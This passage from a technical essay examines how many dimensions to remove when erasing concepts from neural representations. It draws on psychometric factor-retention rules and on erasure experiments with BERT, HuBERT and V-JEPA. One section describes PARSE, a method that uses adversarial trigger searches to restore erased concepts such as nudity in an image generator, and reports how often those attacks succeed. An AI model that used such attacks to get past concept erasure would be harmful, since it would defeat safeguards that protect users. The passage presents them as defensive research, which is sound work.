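MAP correctly chooses two components when the loadings are 0.8, but it chooses only one when they are 0.7, even with no sampling error. Removing a component overcorrects, because what remains of its three items must add up to zero, which gives them partial correlations of −0.5. The sociability items originally correlated 0.49, so removing their component slightly raises the average squared correlation, which MAP tries to minimize.

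More generally, removing the shared factor from n equally correlated items leaves partial correlations of −1/(n − 1). MAP therefore keeps the factor only if the original correlation r is greater than 1/(n − 1). That factor's eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, so in this simple case MAP keeps only factors with eigenvalues above two.

### How often the rules are right

In 1986, Zwick and Velicer compared five rules for choosing the number of components. The eigenvalues-above-one rule severely overestimated the number, while the scree plot was generally accurate but variable. Parallel analysis did well, and Dobriban and Owen report that about 65% of its errors in that study were overestimates.

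Achim tested harder cases in 14,400 simulated datasets, which had three or six factors, 75 to 300 respondents, and correlations of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 between factors. In half of the datasets, one factor affected only two items. The table shows how often each rule found the right number of factors for different eigenvalues of the weakest factor. The last column is Achim's preferred version of NEST.

| Smallest true eigenvalue | Parallel analysis | MAP | Comparison data | NEST |
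|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 36.2% | 6.7% | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 74.0% | 12.0% | 38.5% | 90.0% |
| Above 2 | 95.3% | 85.0% | 45.9% | 96.3% |
| All datasets | 57.7% | 32.9% | 38.6% | 82.5% |

MAP's accuracy jumped from 12% to 85% when the weakest eigenvalue exceeded two, as expected from the calculation above. Parallel analysis was wrong in 42% of the datasets, and nearly all of its errors were underestimates. It overestimated in fewer than 0.1% of the datasets.

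This is the opposite of what Zwick and Velicer found. Achim attributes parallel analysis's reputation for overestimating to simulations that, unlike these, included items unrelated to any common factor. Strongly correlated factors also make underestimates more likely, because most of their variance goes into one large eigenvalue, which leaves the others small. Whether a rule overestimates or underestimates therefore depends on the data as well as on the rule.

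The ranking of the rules can also change from one simulation study to another. When John Ruscio and Brendan Roche introduced comparison data in 2012, it found the correct number of factors in 87.1% of their simulations, compared with 76.4% for parallel analysis and 59.6% for MAP. Their datasets had at least 200 respondents and up to 60 items. In Achim's simulations, comparison data was correct 38.6% of the time.

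Achim also developed the winning version of NEST, so independent tests matter. A German dissertation, *Neues zum Faktorenzahlproblem*, found that NEST has an advantage over parallel analysis only under some conditions. For items with only two possible answers, one version of NEST was the most accurate method, but it required samples of about 500.

Researchers have not agreed on a statistical rule for choosing the number. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?* (2025), a review of the simulation studies, recommends different methods for different kinds of data and more caution with overly simple rules. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods and describes the choice as still difficult, especially for large factor models. Neural representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, more than almost any questionnaire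 has items.

### A version for erasure

The idea behind parallel analysis should work on the cross-covariance matrix between a network's representations and the concept labels. Each singular value of that matrix measures how strongly one direction in the representations covaries with some combination of the labels. Shuffling the labels shows how large these values would be by chance. Applying parallel analysis directly to the representations wouldn't work, because it would count every strong pattern in them, including those unrelated to the concept.

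The following procedure is a proposal based on parallel analysis, not an established method:

1. Centre the representations and the labels, calculate their cross-covariance, and find its singular values.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, recalculate the largest singular value, and repeat this 1,000 times.
3. If the real value exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, accept its direction. Otherwise, stop.
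4. Remove the accepted direction from the representations and the matching combination from the labels. Then return to step 2 and test the next singular value.

The rank to remove is the number of accepted directions. Shuffling the labels leaves every representation and the size of every class unchanged, so it breaks only the link between representations and labels. Step 4 prevents shadowing, in which differences between classes along an accepted direction count as noise and raise the threshold for the next direction.

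To see how this might work, take the earlier example with three equally common classes, whose means were (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with noise of standard deviation one. Now suppose the representation has another 766 coordinates that contain only noise. The true singular values are 0.82 and 0.47, so the right answer is two. A rough calculation gives these typical results:

| Examples | First singular value | Its threshold | Second singular value | Its threshold |
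|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 300 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With 100 examples, the second direction would pass only about half the time. With 300 or more, both should nearly always pass.

The singular values are much too large in small samples because noise in 768 coordinates adds to them. This is a problem for spectral removal, whose stopping rule compares each singular value with the largest. With 100 examples, a second direction made entirely of noise would typically have a singular value 89% as large as the first, and the real second direction has one 93% as large, so a fixed cutoff could hardly separate them. With 3,000 examples, the figures are 34% and 64%, so a cutoff of one half would work. Shuffling adjusts for sample size automatically.

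### What the shuffling test can't decide

For a concept with two labels, the cross-covariance has only one nonzero singular value, so the test can only give zero or one as the number of dimensions to remove. For gender, it might give zero if a small dataset contains no detectable linear signal.

The test is more useful for concepts with many labels. The 28 professions in the biographies allow up to 27 dimensions, and some of these may separate the classes too weakly to detect. The test might also help with the English news articles that Fan and colleagues studied, where the K − 1 rule allows dozens of dimensions, many of them probably noise.

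This advantage disappears with enough data. The thresholds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so even tiny differences between classes eventually exceed them, and the number of dimensions chosen approaches the full rank of the cross-covariance. With millions of labelled examples, the rule would usually choose K − 1.

Some researchers estimate a concept subspace from paired differences instead, such as "he" minus "she" and "king" minus "queen". A matrix of 50 such differences can have up to 50 nonzero singular values, so a test could recommend more than one dimension for gender. But the shuffling has to change, because swapping the two words in a pair only reverses the sign of a row, which leaves the singular values unchanged. Flipping the sign of each number in the matrix independently would work better, because it breaks up any pattern the rows share. Even then, a direction could pass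 for reasons unrelated to gender, such as a difference in word frequency that most of the pairs share.

Detecting a direction also takes less data than estimating it well. Dobriban and Owen make this point about factors, and one version of their method uses a higher threshold that keeps only factors whose removal from the data improves the estimates. In the three-class example with 300 examples, the second direction passes the shuffling test, but its estimate would typically be about 63 degrees from the true direction. Although the test would give the right number of dimensions, removing the estimated direction would leave most of the signal behind.

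The examples must also be independent. If a dataset contains 100 recordings of each speaker and the concept is the speaker's accent, shuffling the labels among individual recordings would make the thresholds too low, because recordings of the same speaker resemble each other for many reasons besides accent. The labels should be shuffled among speakers instead, which leaves far fewer independent cases.

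The test also can't detect nonlinear information. In the earlier example with doctors and lawyers, men and women have equal means, so the test would put the number of dimensions to remove at zero. A similar test could check for differences in variance by comparing the largest eigenvalues of Σ₊ − Σ₋ with those computed after shuffling the labels. For a concept with two labels, this could suggest how many of MANCE's covariance directions to remove, but it would miss other kinds of nonlinear information.

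Finally, the singular values contain no information about collateral damage. In the tilted version of the three-class example, the second direction would easily pass the test, but removing it also damages the other property. The test can list directions worth considering, but someone still has to measure the damage and decide whether the protection justifies it.

### Adding dimensions when an attack succeeds

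Recent methods choose ranks by looking at results instead of comparing with chance. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) uses attacks on an image generator to decide how many dimensions to remove. Its method, PARSE, edits the vectors through which the words of a prompt influence the image. It first searches the model's vocabulary for words that push images towards the unwanted concept, such as nudity. It then takes the directions of those words, subtracts any part they share with a set of directions to keep, and removes what remains.

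Next, the method searches for an artificial word that makes the edited model produce the concept again. If v is the vector for this trigger, PARSE calculates the part that lies outside both the erased and the retained directions:

r = (I − RRᵀ)(I − EEᵀ)v / ‖v‖

The columns of R span the retained directions and those of E span the erased ones. If the length of r exceeds a threshold η, which Saha and colleagues set at 0.6, the method adds the direction of r to the erased subspace. It repeats the search up to five times, so this stage removes at most five extra dimensions.

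The table shows how often an attack brought the concept back, with and without this stage. The attack optimises the numbers that represent a word until the concept reappears.

| Erased concept | Without extra dimensions | With extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Van Gogh's style | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Garbage trucks | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The extra dimensions helped most with nudity, without reducing the quality of unrelated images. This attack resembles the search that PARSE uses to choose its extra dimensions, so it may make the method look better than it is. But the success rate of a different attack, which searches for ordinary text prompts, also fell for nudity, from 20.0% to 2.7%.

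The choice of threshold, η, made little difference. With η at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the first attack brought nudity back 3.5%, 3.4% and 3.4% of the time. This suggests that few triggers fell close enough to the threshold for the choice to matter.

PARSE adds nothing when r is small, meaning that 36% or less of the trigger's squared length lies outside both subspaces. The rest may lie in the erased subspace, in which case the edit already covers it. But it may also lie in the retained subspace, in which case the trigger still works and PARSE leaves it in place to protect other concepts. We therefore can't tell from the length of r alone whether the rule stopped because the concept is gone or because removing more of it would do too much damage.

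The size of the retained subspace R also affects how much of the concept the method can remove. Saha and colleagues retain about 40,000 words on average, far more than the number of coordinates in each vector. If R spanned all of those words, it would probably fill the whole space and leave nothing to erase, so the method must represent them with fewer directions.

### Choosing a rank by how well the model behaves

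Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, choose a rank for a different purpose. Steering adds a vector to a language model's representations to make it express a concept, such as fear. The usual vector is a difference between average representations, but it often includes unrelated features of the examples, such as their topic. Xenos and colleagues filter these out by projecting the vector onto the k leading eigenvectors of

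A = S − r × (average S of the other concepts)

S measures how widely the target concept's representations spread around a common centre. The weight r controls how strongly the method avoids directions in which the other concepts' representations also spread. Here k is the number of dimensions the filter keeps. The method always adds a single vector and removes no dimensions from the model's representations.

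In one study, researchers chose k and r for each concept by cross-validation. They split the test prompts into three groups, scored how well each setting steered the model, and picked the final setting by majority vote. The values of k varied widely between models, even for the same concept.

| Concept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Openness | 32 | 1 | 1 |
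| Anger | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Fear | 1 | 16 | 4 |

The scores changed little with k, so small differences could easily have decided which value was chosen. The results therefore don't show that fear has one dimension in Llama and 16 in Qwen. On a benchmark of 50 varied concepts, Llama scored 0.78 out of 2 when the researchers tuned both settings and 0.75 when they fixed k at 32 and tuned only r. Fixing r as well lowered the score to 0.61, so r mattered much more than k. Several of the chosen k values were also 32, the largest allowed, and might have been higher without that limit.

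A cutoff at zero on the eigenvalues of A would make k depend on the choice of r. An eigenvalue is positive when the target's spread along that direction is more than r times the average spread of the other concepts. If the target has a spread of 4 along some direction and the others average 1, the direction passes with r = 3 and fails with r = 5. The values of r that Xenos and colleagues selected ranged from 0 to 300.

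Cross-validation on steering scores can't directly determine how many dimensions to remove, because a steering vector needs to capture only enough of a concept to change the model's behaviour, while erasure has to remove every direction from which a probe could read the concept. Cross-validation would still work if the score measured leakage and collateral damage instead. Saillenfest and Lemberger do something similar when they use a threshold or a plateau to choose a rank for LEOPARD.

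One steering experiment also suggests that a good label can help more than a tuned rank. Xenos and colleagues deliberately built steering vectors from sets of examples in which about 90% shared a topic. Without the filter, the average score for ten concepts fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while their method scored 0.543. Using the topic labels to remove only the one topic direction from each vector scored 0.583.

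## Does the chosen number hold on new data?

Someone who chooses a rank on one dataset usually wants the edit to work on other data too. This raises three separate questions: whether the same procedure would choose the same number on the new data, whether it would find the same subspace, and whether the original edit still hides the concept.

The K − 1 rule gives one dimension for gender in any dataset, even when the direction is poorly estimated, so getting the same number on new data doesn't show that the edit works. An edit can also work on new data even if the subspace changes. Suppose two edits each remove the direction that carries the concept and nine noise directions. If the noise directions differ, the two subspaces share only one direction, but both edits erase the concept.

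A method can select nearly the same subspace on different splits of the data and still fail to erase the concept. Jin and colleagues tested how well each of V-JEPA 2's 1,024 coordinates, on its own, predicted whether a hand in a first-person video had just touched an object, and selected the best 50. Across 20 random splits of the data, any two selections shared about 46 coordinates on average. Fixing the 50 coordinates at their average values lowered an existing probe's score by 0.052 more than fixing 50 random ones. For a newly trained probe, the extra drop was only 0.001, so the other coordinates must have carried much the same information.

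### Testing on data the edit has not seen

Earlier erasure experiments often used the same examples to find the subspace and to train the new probe. With LEACE, a linear probe cannot learn anything from those examples, because LEACE's guarantee covers exactly those examples. Naowarat and colleagues therefore split each dataset into three parts, using one to find the subspace, one to train a new linear probe, and one to score the probe.

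They applied LEACE to BERT's representations of biographies, erasing gender in one experiment and profession in the other. They then repeated both experiments on five copies of BERT fine-tuned to predict profession. The last two columns show the error rate of a new probe for the concept they did not erase.

| Concept erased | Version of BERT | Leakage | Guessing | Error on other concept, before | Error on other concept, after |
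|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Original | 58.6% | 53.5% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Gender | Fine-tuned | 68.5% | 53.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Profession | Original | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.9% | 15.1% |
| Profession | Fine-tuned | 38.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 13.8% |

In the original BERT, the probe's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after erasing profession, but not after erasing gender. This doesn't necessarily mean that profession was erased more completely, because accuracy is a coarse measure when there are 28 professions. A faint trace of someone's profession will seldom make that profession look more likely than the most common one, so the probe may keep guessing the most common one even though some information remains.

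Erasing profession also did much more damage. The edit removes up to 27 dimensions, and a probe restricted to those dimensions predicted gender with 73.4% accuracy. Someone who ran only the gender experiment would have missed this overlap between the two concepts.

Fine-tuning did not change the number of dimensions, but gender leakage rose from 5.1 to 15.0 points above guessing. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make the representations more redundant. Another possible reason is that the networks had been trained on the biographies used to find the subspace. If so, they may have represented those biographies differently from new ones, and the subspace would fit the new ones less well.

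### Speakers the edit has never heard

Naowarat and colleagues found a much larger failure in HuBERT, a network that turns each short slice of speech into a 768-dimensional representation. They studied two concepts, the speaker's identity and the phone (which of 39 speech sounds the person was making).

They found the subspaces using five hours of recordings from 40 people. A different 40 people supplied the speech for training and testing the probes, so the speaker labels were all new, while the 39 phones stayed the same.

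Before any edit, a probe correctly identified the 40 new speakers 79.9% of the time. After LEACE removed the speaker subspace, the probe still succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When Naowarat and colleagues instead found the subspace from the same recordings that trained the probe, its accuracy fell to 2.7%. They count 40 dimensions in the subspace, one per speaker, although the K − 1 rule allows at most 39. Removing about 40 dimensions therefore hid the speakers only when the subspace was found from their own recordings.

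Information about phones also leaked, though less. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 29.6%, while guessing would give 7.8%. New labels can't explain this. Sampling noise is also unlikely to be the main cause, because five hours of speech contains hundreds of thousands of slices. But the slices came from only 40 people, whose average "s" or "a" probably differs from that of another 40 people.

Naowarat and colleagues then used recordings of 1,172 people to find speaker subspaces and removed between 40 and 768 dimensions. They tested every edit on the same new speakers as before.

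| People used to find the subspace | Dimensions removed, of 768 | Accuracy on new speakers | Error on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 40 | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,172 | 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 1,172 | 200 | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| 1,172 | 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 1,172 | 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 1,172 | 600 | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| 1,172 | 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |
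| 1,172 | 768 | 2.7% | 92.1% |

Using 29 times as many people helped, but with 40 dimensions removed, the probe was still nearly 15 times as accurate as guessing. Removing 500 dimensions lowered leakage to 6.9% and raised the error on phones by only about five points. Going from 500 to 700 lowered leakage by another 3.2 points but raised the error by 19.5, so removing the extra 200 dimensions is worthwhile only if a point of leakage matters more than six times as much as a point of error.

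After 500 dimensions were removed, a probe could still recognise phones 82.9% of the time from the remaining 268. The removed dimensions also contained phone information, since a probe restricted to them recognised phones 69.8% of the time. Other kinds of information, such as a speaker's emotions, may be less redundant, but the experiment didn't measure them.

All these results come from HuBERT's eleventh layer. Speakers were easier to identify in the earliest layers, but leakage was also higher there. The speaker subspace that LEACE found from 40 people did not work well on other people in any layer.

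### Why new labels need more dimensions

The K − 1 rule counts the differences between the classes in the data. If the data contain two speakers who differ only in pitch, removing the pitch direction hides which of them is talking. But two other speakers might have the same pitch and differ in how nasal they sound, and the same edit would not hide which of those two is talking.

As a rough model, suppose each person's average representation varies equally in s directions. The differences among K people span K − 1 dimensions, and removing those dimensions takes out, on average, (K − 1)/s of the squared distance between two new people. If s is 200 and K is 40, that is 39/200, or about 20%. Real voices surely vary more in some directions than in others, so the first 40 speakers capture more than this formula predicts. The weaker directions still matter in combination, which would explain why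 leakage in HuBERT fell quickly at first and then slowly over hundreds of dimensions.

With 1,172 speakers, the rule has the opposite problem. It allows 1,171 dimensions, more than the 768 in the representation. The class means may then differ in every direction. If they do, hiding all the training speakers exactly would mean deleting the whole representation. So for the same concept in the same network, the K − 1 rule can allow 39 dimensions or all 768, depending on the number of speakers.

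Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and the world's languages. It would also affect the news sources that Fan and colleagues studied, because an edit fitted to dozens of newspapers may not work on another. With open-ended labels like these, someone has to choose how many of the strongest directions to remove and test that number on classes left out of the fitting.

### A wrong direction can look like a missing dimension

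An edit that removes enough dimensions can still leave leakage on new data if the direction it removes is badly estimated. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, where one coordinate out of 1,024 was relevant, all of the leakage came from this estimation error.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. The estimated direction is the difference between two class averages. Along the true coordinate, the classes differ by δ, which is about 1.6 here. Along each of the other d − 1 coordinates the true difference is zero, but with n examples split equally between the classes, chance produces a difference with variance 4/n. The angle θ between the estimated and true directions is therefore roughly given by

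tan θ = √(4(d − 1)/n) / δ

By the earlier estimates, the angle θ between the estimated and true directions is 76 degrees with 100 examples and 24 degrees with 8,000. Removing the estimated direction leaves sin²θ of the true direction's squared length, which is 94% with 100 examples and 17% with 8,000. Reducing the angle to 10 degrees, which would leave 3%, would take about 52,000 examples.

After the edit fitted to 8,000 examples, the new probe scored only 0.572, where 0.5 is chance. But Jin and colleagues trained this probe on only 2,000 examples, so its own direction was poorly estimated. By a similar calculation, a linear probe with unlimited training data would score about 0.69 after the same edit. A leakage test can therefore underestimate how much of the concept remains when the probe has too little training data.

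Fitting the edit to more examples also reduced leakage in real representations. Jin and colleagues used a version of LEACE to hide whether a hand was touching an object. With photographs, a new probe scored 0.876 when they fitted the edit to 100 examples and 0.647 with 6,000. With video frames, the score fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. The concept has two labels, so removing one dimension should be enough to hide it from linear probes if its direction is known exactly.

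To tell the two causes apart, we can keep the number of removed dimensions fixed and add data. If leakage keeps falling towards chance, the direction was the problem. If it levels off well above chance, we probably need to remove more dimensions. Speaker identity in HuBERT seems to leak mainly because too few dimensions were removed. Leakage was still 39.7% after a huge increase in the number of people, but fell to 23.8% when 100 dimensions were removed instead of 40, using the same people.

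### Strong factors need fewer respondents

Psychometricians have studied how much data it takes to find the same factors again. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (1999), MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues drew 3,600 samples from simulated populations with known factors. They rotated each sample's factors to match the true ones as closely as possible, then calculated the cosine of the angle between each sample factor and its true counterpart. They rated a cosine above 0.98 as excellent, 0.92 to 0.98 as good, and below 0.68 as terrible.

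Communality, the share of an item's variance that the factors explain, had the most influence. It accounted for 41% of the variation in the results, compared with 15% for sample size. Sixty respondents were enough for a good match when communalities were between 0.6 and 0.8 and 20 items measured three factors, but even 400 were too few when communalities were between 0.2 and 0.4 and the items measured seven factors. MacCallum and colleagues therefore reject any fixed rule for the minimum sample size.

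Their follow-up with the same main title, *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 2001), added 180 minor factors to the simulated populations, so the fitted model was only approximately right. The degree of misfit hardly mattered, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how well the samples recovered the major factors.

Every analysis in both simulations started with the correct number of factors, so the results show when an analyst will find the same factors again, but not when a rule will lead to the same number of factors.

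The main lesson probably carries over to erasure, because the formula for θ has the same form. A larger difference between the classes (δ) makes up for a smaller sample. But erasure needs more accuracy than factor analysis. A cosine of 0.92, which MacCallum and colleagues call good, is an angle of 23 degrees. A factor with that much error would still be easy to recognise and name, but erasing a direction with the same error would leave 15% of the concept's squared length behind, and a probe with enough data could find it.

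### When the sample adds a dimension

More data won't help if the way people collected it creates extra dimensions. *Risky Business* simulated answers from 2,000 respondents at a time to questions that all measured a single trait. The trait's distribution varied between populations. In some it was bell-shaped, in others it was skewed or spread evenly, and in the rest it had two peaks. With ten questions, two common rules found more than one factor this often:

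| Distribution of the trait | Eigenvalues above one | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 63% | 43% |
| Bell-shaped | 55% | 36% |
| Even | 11% | 3% |
| Two peaks | 0% | 0% |

The answer categories cause the problem. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and hardly anyone agrees with another, the answers to the two can't correlate strongly, even if both measure the same trait perfectly. Popular statements correlate better with each other than with unpopular ones, and this may appear in the analysis as a second factor. Using correlations designed for ordered categories reduced parallel analysis's errors to 16% for the skewed trait and 5% for the bell-shaped one.

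Two teams could therefore give the same questionnaire to different populations and choose different numbers of factors, even though the questions measure one trait in both. *Risky Business* also points out that teams who study similar populations can easily replicate a factor that isn't real, so agreement between two samples is weak evidence for a factor if both samples share the same flaw.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect. Suppose 12 items measure extraversion. Items about different aspects of it correlate 0.36, while items about the same aspect, such as enjoying parties, correlate 0.64. If two items are about parties and the other ten cover ten different aspects, the second eigenvalue is 0.87. If six are about parties, it rises to 1.23, and the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above one adds a factor for parties, even though the people answering are the same.

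Psychologists call the result a bloated specific factor. *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* (2018) deliberately over-represented one narrow aspect of a personality trait in 25 sets of analyses. In 23 of them, that aspect split off from the rest of the trait. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* reports a similar result from 1,553 participants. Using many closely related scales can by itself make problems with the sense of self appear to fall outside the five main personality traits, as they previously had.

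Near-duplicate items also make the number unstable. *Exploratory Graph Analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* notes that they may form a separate minor factor in some samples but not in others. *Disentangling Wording and Substantive Factors in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale* suggests that extra factors in that scale may come partly from how its items are worded and partly from combining religious and nonreligious respondents.

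### Prompts built from a few templates

Researchers often build the examples for a concept subspace from templates, producing sentences such as "The doctor said that he was late" and "The doctor said that she was late". Hundreds of sentences from one template resemble hundreds of questions about parties. We are inferring this from the psychometric results, but we can work out what should happen in a simple case.

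Suppose someone uses five templates and subtracts the representation of each "she" sentence from that of the matching "he" sentence. Each difference is the sum of two parts, both of length one. The first is gender, which is the same for all templates. The second is noise that depends on the template, and it is at right angles to gender and to the noise from the other templates.

The differences then span five dimensions, however many sentences there are. The first dimension accounts for 60% of the differences' total squared length, and the other four account for 10% each. With enough sentences, all five would pass a test that treats the sentences as independent.

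Another researcher with five different templates would also find five dimensions, so the number would seem to replicate even though the two subspaces would be mostly different. One direction in the second subspace would be at an angle of about 34 degrees to the first subspace, and the other four would be at right angles to all of it.

Averaging the differences into a single direction works better, but the result is still 24 degrees from the true gender direction. Adding more sentences from the same templates doesn't reduce this error, but using 50 templates reduces it to 8 degrees. Xenos and colleagues saw a related problem with steering vectors, which worked much worse when about 90% of the examples shared a topic.

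### A resampling check

Psychologists sometimes test a questionnaire's factors by drawing small samples from a large one. MacCallum and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Barrett and Kline, who had 491 people's scores on 16 personality scales and found that 48 people were enough to recover the factors of the full sample. A similar check for erasure could cover the number, the subspace and the edit:

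1. Identify the independent units, such as speakers, source videos or templates, and always keep a unit's examples together.
2. Reserve some units for training new probes and others for testing them.
3. Split the remaining units randomly into halves. Run the whole procedure on each half, including the rule that chooses the rank. Repeat this about 100 times and record the spread of ranks.
4. Measure the principal angles between the subspaces from each pair of halves, using the same rank for both.
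5. Fit edits to all the units from step 3, at several ranks across the recorded spread. Measure leakage and collateral damage on the reserved units.
6. Apply the same edits to a second dataset from a different source, and train new probes there.

Splitting the data into halves is safer than the usual bootstrap, which draws units at random and allows repeats. A bootstrap sample of 40 speakers contains only about 25 different people, so the K − 1 rule would give a lower number just because of the repeats. However, each half contains less data than the final fit uses, so the angles will tend to look somewhat worse than they should.

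Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the angles. For example, suppose one plane is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosines are 1 and 0.8, so the planes share one direction and differ by 37 degrees in the other.

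All the angles should be measured in the same coordinates, because stretching the coordinates changes the angles. Jin and colleagues therefore use the same standardisation for every split when they compare subspaces. An oblique edit such as LEACE needs two comparisons, one for the directions it subtracts and another for the weights that determine how much it subtracts.

The angles also need to be compared with those between random subspaces. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88 degrees apart, so an angle of 30 degrees shows real agreement, even though removing a direction that is 30 degrees off would leave a quarter of the concept's squared length. Small angles mean much less between large subspaces, because any two 500-dimensional subspaces of HuBERT's 768-dimensional representation must share at least 232 dimensions.

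Some patterns of results suggest what to do next:

| Chosen ranks | Principal angles | Leakage on new data | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary | Mostly small | Low at every rank in the spread | Use the lowest of these ranks |
| Agree | Large | High | Add more units before adding dimensions |
| Agree | Small | High for new labels only | Add more labels and dimensions |
| Agree | Small | High on the second dataset only | Refit with data from both sources |

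Close agreement between samples can't replace the leakage tests, because every sample can give a poor edit. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, a one-dimensional edit used a covariance matrix estimated from only 200 photographs. Across five different samples of 200, a probe for hand contact still scored between 0.830 and 0.845 after the edit. When all 17,206 photographs were used to estimate the matrix, the score fell to 0.639.

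The second dataset should differ in ways likely to matter when people use the edit. The HuBERT experiments used audiobook recordings, so telephone calls would be a good test for an edit meant to protect callers. If the edit hides new audiobook readers but not callers, the remedy is to refit it with some recordings of calls. Removing more dimensions chosen from audiobooks would probably damage the speech information without hiding the callers.
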